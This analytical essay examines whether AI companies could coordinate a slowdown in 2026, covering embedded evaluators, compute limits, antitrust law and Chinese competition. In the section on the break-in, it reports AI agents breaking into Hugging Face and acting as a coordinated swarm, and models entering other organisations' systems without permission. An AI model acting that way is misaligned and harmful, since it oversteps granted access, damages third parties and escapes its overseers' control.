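Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. But a bank supervisor works for a public authority, and the bank can't dismiss them. An evaluator invited in by a company may lose access by being too critical, unless a law protects it. Amodei now wants such a law. The outside auditor in the White House accord doesn't fill this gap, because its reports go to the company's own board and not to its rivals. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scale and scope of their own oversight.

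Rivals also have to trust the evaluator. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that many critics don't. Some safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free and take money from funders concerned with human extinction. Anthropic has named METR as a possible evaluator, but sceptics say financial and personal ties between the two make METR unacceptable to competitors. Some people with connections in Washington told Axios they might set up their own evaluators.

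A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is keeping to an agreed pace, and that an embedded evaluator would report 90 percent of breaches and never raise a false alarm. If the evaluator reports nothing, the company should be 91 percent sure that its rival is keeping to the pace. But if the company also thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the evaluator is too friendly with the rival to report anything, the same silence should make it only 68 percent sure, barely above a trust threshold of two thirds. Several evaluators with different funders and histories would help more than one very skilful evaluator, provided that their blind spots differed.

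The evaluators would also need to know what to measure. The computing power a company uses for training is easier to measure than improvements in its algorithms, but a limit on computing power would miss much of the progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced in the world, needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a company could double its effective training every year without exceeding the limit.

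Measuring what models can do avoids this problem, but METR and Anthropic have already found it difficult to say whether a model has crossed a threshold. Kaplan still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it makes sense to watch both computing power and capabilities. A delay to one training run, like Anthropic's, leaves researchers free to keep improving their algorithms, which may partly explain why its estimated effect is so small.

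### Whether a joint slowdown would cost anything

Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." The claim about commercial advantage is plausible if it means a company's position relative to its rivals, because that position wouldn't change if every company slowed down by the same amount.

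The model of a common disaster made the same assumption. Before counting any disaster, each company earned 5 whether both cooperated or both defected. In the version where a second careless company added no further risk, a company had to be at least 75 percent sure that its rival would cooperate. If slowing down together cost each company a tenth of its earnings, leaving it with 4.5, it would have to be 86 percent sure. If it cost a fifth, the company would have to be certain. The agreement could therefore become fragile even if Amodei's claim were only slightly wrong.

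Slowing down seems likely to cost AI companies some money, since customers may spend less on models that improve slowly, and others could switch to developers who stayed outside the agreement. Stock markets around the world dipped on the Monday after the September essay, as investors considered what slower AI progress would do to economic growth. That dip covers far more than the AI companies, so we can't use it to estimate what they would lose.

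Even if Amodei is right about relative positions, a joint slowdown would appeal to some companies more than others. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have said that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could lock in their lead. A company in fifth place that expects to catch up within a year would lose that chance. Its payoff *a* might be no better than its *d*, in which case more trust would not persuade it to slow down. An agreement could offer such companies something in return, such as shared safety tools, which would be a smaller sacrifice for the leaders than a place in the ranking.

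By Amodei's argument, AI companies benefit a lot if they all slow down, but a company that carries on while the others slow down still gains ground. The companies would therefore still need evaluators or penalties.

The White House accord offers a different shared gain, which is public confidence. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the aim was to give the public and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", and as describing the accord as a start. Chemical companies sought the same kind of goodwill through Responsible Care, and members who ignored its codes benefited too. The AI companies have agreed to outside audits from the beginning, which Responsible Care did not require until 2005. But a signatory that audits itself badly can still enjoy the public's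 confidence until something goes wrong.

### What the break-in changed

Amodei gave two reasons for supporting a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group, with some sacrificing themselves for the others. The attack did only minor damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that the danger would grow as models improved.

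This striking estimate concerns when such an attack might become possible, not how likely it is. It therefore doesn't show whether Amodei would now give a higher figure than he did at an Axios event in September 2025, when he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at about 25 percent. His conclusions about slowing development have changed more clearly. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Models are now capable enough to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

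Amodei also urged every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it. American nuclear operators reached a similar conclusion after Three Mile Island. AI companies had their own reasons to agree, since Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission and Meta had also disclosed an incident.

How much a careful company can achieve alone depends partly on whether these similar incidents had separate causes. If several developers' agents can each break out independently, each careless developer probably adds some danger. In the common-disaster model, a large enough loss then gives a company reason to be careful even if its rivals are not. If all the incidents came from one shared training method, one company's caution would achieve less, and the companies would need to change the method together.

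The size of the feared loss also matters. Olson reported in September that investors expected Anthropic to be worth about $2 trillion when it went public. A company that valuable could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the threat of lawsuits could influence it if victims could prove it was at fault. But it could not pay for a much larger catastrophe. Amodei's November essay therefore supports both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough.

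The break-in seems to have changed some companies' conduct more than others'. All four leading companies endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, but two and a half months passed before Anthropic announced its delay, which Amodei attributed to a higher standard of safety and not to any incident. This gives some support to Tan's doubt that warning shots slow a race. The accident did quickly change what executives were willing to say in front of their rivals.

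### Other reasons to call for a slowdown

Companies that wanted to appear cautious had plenty of motives in September 2026 besides fear of an accident.

Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators wanted to act against AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced systems. The accord fits this explanation well. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the companies made voluntary promises and that the vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

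Anthropic's later conduct fits this explanation less well. If the aim had been to get past the election, we would expect the company to lose interest afterwards, but it announced its delay 27 days after the vote. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a federal law covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposed any weakening of liability. A company trying to escape regulation would be more likely to ask Congress to overrule the states.

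Public opinion could explain much of the same behaviour. Data centres were unpopular, and talk of AI disasters frightened many people. An Anthropic researcher had also recently resigned with a public warning about the technology. Responding to public opinion is hard to distinguish from sincere concern for safety, since both lead a company to advertise its caution. The two differ more in matters the public can't see, such as how much computing power a company gives its safety researchers, and an embedded evaluator could report on those.

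The companies' stock-market plans gave them reasons both for and against slowing down. Anthropic hoped to raise about $100 billion, and a reputation for responsibility might attract investors and reduce the risk of lawsuits. But a chief executive who warns of disaster and postpones the next product during a share sale also gives investors reasons to pay less. On balance, the timing probably made Anthropic's delay more expensive and therefore more convincing.

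The accusation of seeking favourable rules predates the September essay. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that it keeps cheap generic drugs off the market. It objects in particular to restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Fixed costs are a real concern because they burden smaller companies more. If evaluators and audits cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half for one with $100 million. Applying the rules only to the largest developers would avoid most of that harm.

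The investor Gavin Baker thinks that Amodei is sincere and also that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business. In the theory of cooperation, a company that profits from safety rules has a higher value of a and is more likely to keep them, so a selfish benefit is no objection. Motives still matter when circumstances change, because a company that supports pacing to protect its lead may stop supporting it after falling behind.

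We can't tell from the events of 2026 which motive or which of the three factors mattered most, because several things changed within a few months: AI research sped up, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, more than a thousand employees signed a statement, and an election approached. We also can't compare the outcome with that of a similar AI industry where the break-in didn't happen. The events do show that close rivals can endorse the same plan within hours, and that a leading company can postpone a major training run without a law forcing it to. We won't know until 2027 whether one company's restraint spreads, since even Anthropic's delay lasts until January. A matching delay at OpenAI or Google would be good evidence that it does, especially if an evaluator confirmed it.

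### What antitrust law allows

Under US antitrust law, Anthropic may delay its own model for as long as it likes, but if competitors agree to delay theirs, a court could treat the agreement as a restriction on output, like a deal among manufacturers to produce less so that prices rise. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem.

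The lawsuit of September 2026 applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Subscribers pay for a service they expect to improve, and they get less for their money if the developers agree to improve it slowly. This is only an allegation, and publicly praising a rival's essay is not by itself an agreement. But while the endorsements could build trust among the companies because each executive could see the others making them, a plaintiff can point to the same sequence of posts as a sign of coordination.

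Fear of such lawsuits may also stop rivals from talking privately, which would be a serious loss because messages between players restored cooperation in the experiment by Vespa and colleagues. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this would clearly be beneficial. These activities are probably easier to defend than a joint slowdown, because each company remains free to decide what to release and when.

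Altman said that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. He was right about a company's own tests and evaluators. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, but he was writing about limits on the speed of progress. The White House accord doesn't solve this legal problem, since a president's approval does not exempt companies from antitrust law. The regular meetings it calls for would be legally safer if the companies discussed audits and testing methods but not launch dates.

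A law that set the pace would remove the antitrust problem, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other. American companies can also generally lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law. We would therefore expect companies that want to slow down together and have sensible legal advice to appeal to government, although Sacks saw that appeal as a sign of bad faith. The other legally safe option is to act alone, as Anthropic did with its delay. Anthropic could not safely have offered OpenAI in private to wait eight weeks if OpenAI did the same, although that is the right offer to make according to the theory of conditional cooperation.

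### How far Chinese competitors let American companies slow down

No Chinese company joined the calls for a slowdown. Amodei accepts that this limits what American companies can do, because if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers will pull ahead. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

We can work out what such a lead allows. Suppose that Chinese developers are m months behind and keep advancing at the present speed, while American companies slow to a fraction v of it. The gap then closes after m / (1 − v) months:

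| Present lead | American speed | Time until Chinese developers catch up | Total delay to American progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Three quarters | 24 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | Half | 12 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | Three quarters | 48 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | Half | 24 months | 12 months |

If American companies slow down without China, the total delay can't exceed their lead over China, so they could gain between six months and a year. Slowing down gently spreads that delay over a longer period but doesn't increase it. Amodei hopes for an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels, and even one year would use up a full twelve-month lead.

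The American lead might last longer than calculated, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and research, and their progress might slow if American progress did. But American developers could lose customers long before Chinese models became the best in the world. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and some American companies already use them to save money. The US government could restrict Chinese models to prevent this loss of business, but Olson expects that many American businesses would revolt.

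China also makes it harder for American companies to trust one another. Suppose each company is 90 percent sure that each of three American rivals would slow down. The chance that all three would is 73 percent, enough to meet a trust threshold of two thirds. If an agreement also depended on one Chinese developer that was only 30 percent likely to slow down, the chance would fall to 22 percent. American companies might still pace themselves for a while, since the Chinese developer would take time to catch up. But each would have to wonder when the others would decide that their lead had become too small, and would have a reason to speed up slightly before they did.

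Amodei suggests two ways to gain more room to slow down. One is to restrict exports of advanced chips, which would slow Chinese developers, and Amodei backs three such bills in the November essay. The other is to negotiate with China. Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Requiring both countries to test models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Amodei writes that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

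These two approaches may conflict. Export controls lengthen the American lead, but they give China's government less reason to believe that the United States wants a fair agreement. Like an American company in fifth place, a country that is behind has little to gain from a speed limit that keeps it there. China might accept one anyway if it feared losing control of its own systems, or if the limit came with access to safety research.

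The US and Chinese governments have begun with something easier than slowing AI development together. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If a swarm of AI agents from one country ever attacks computers in the other, the hotline could help the two governments tell an accident from an act of war.
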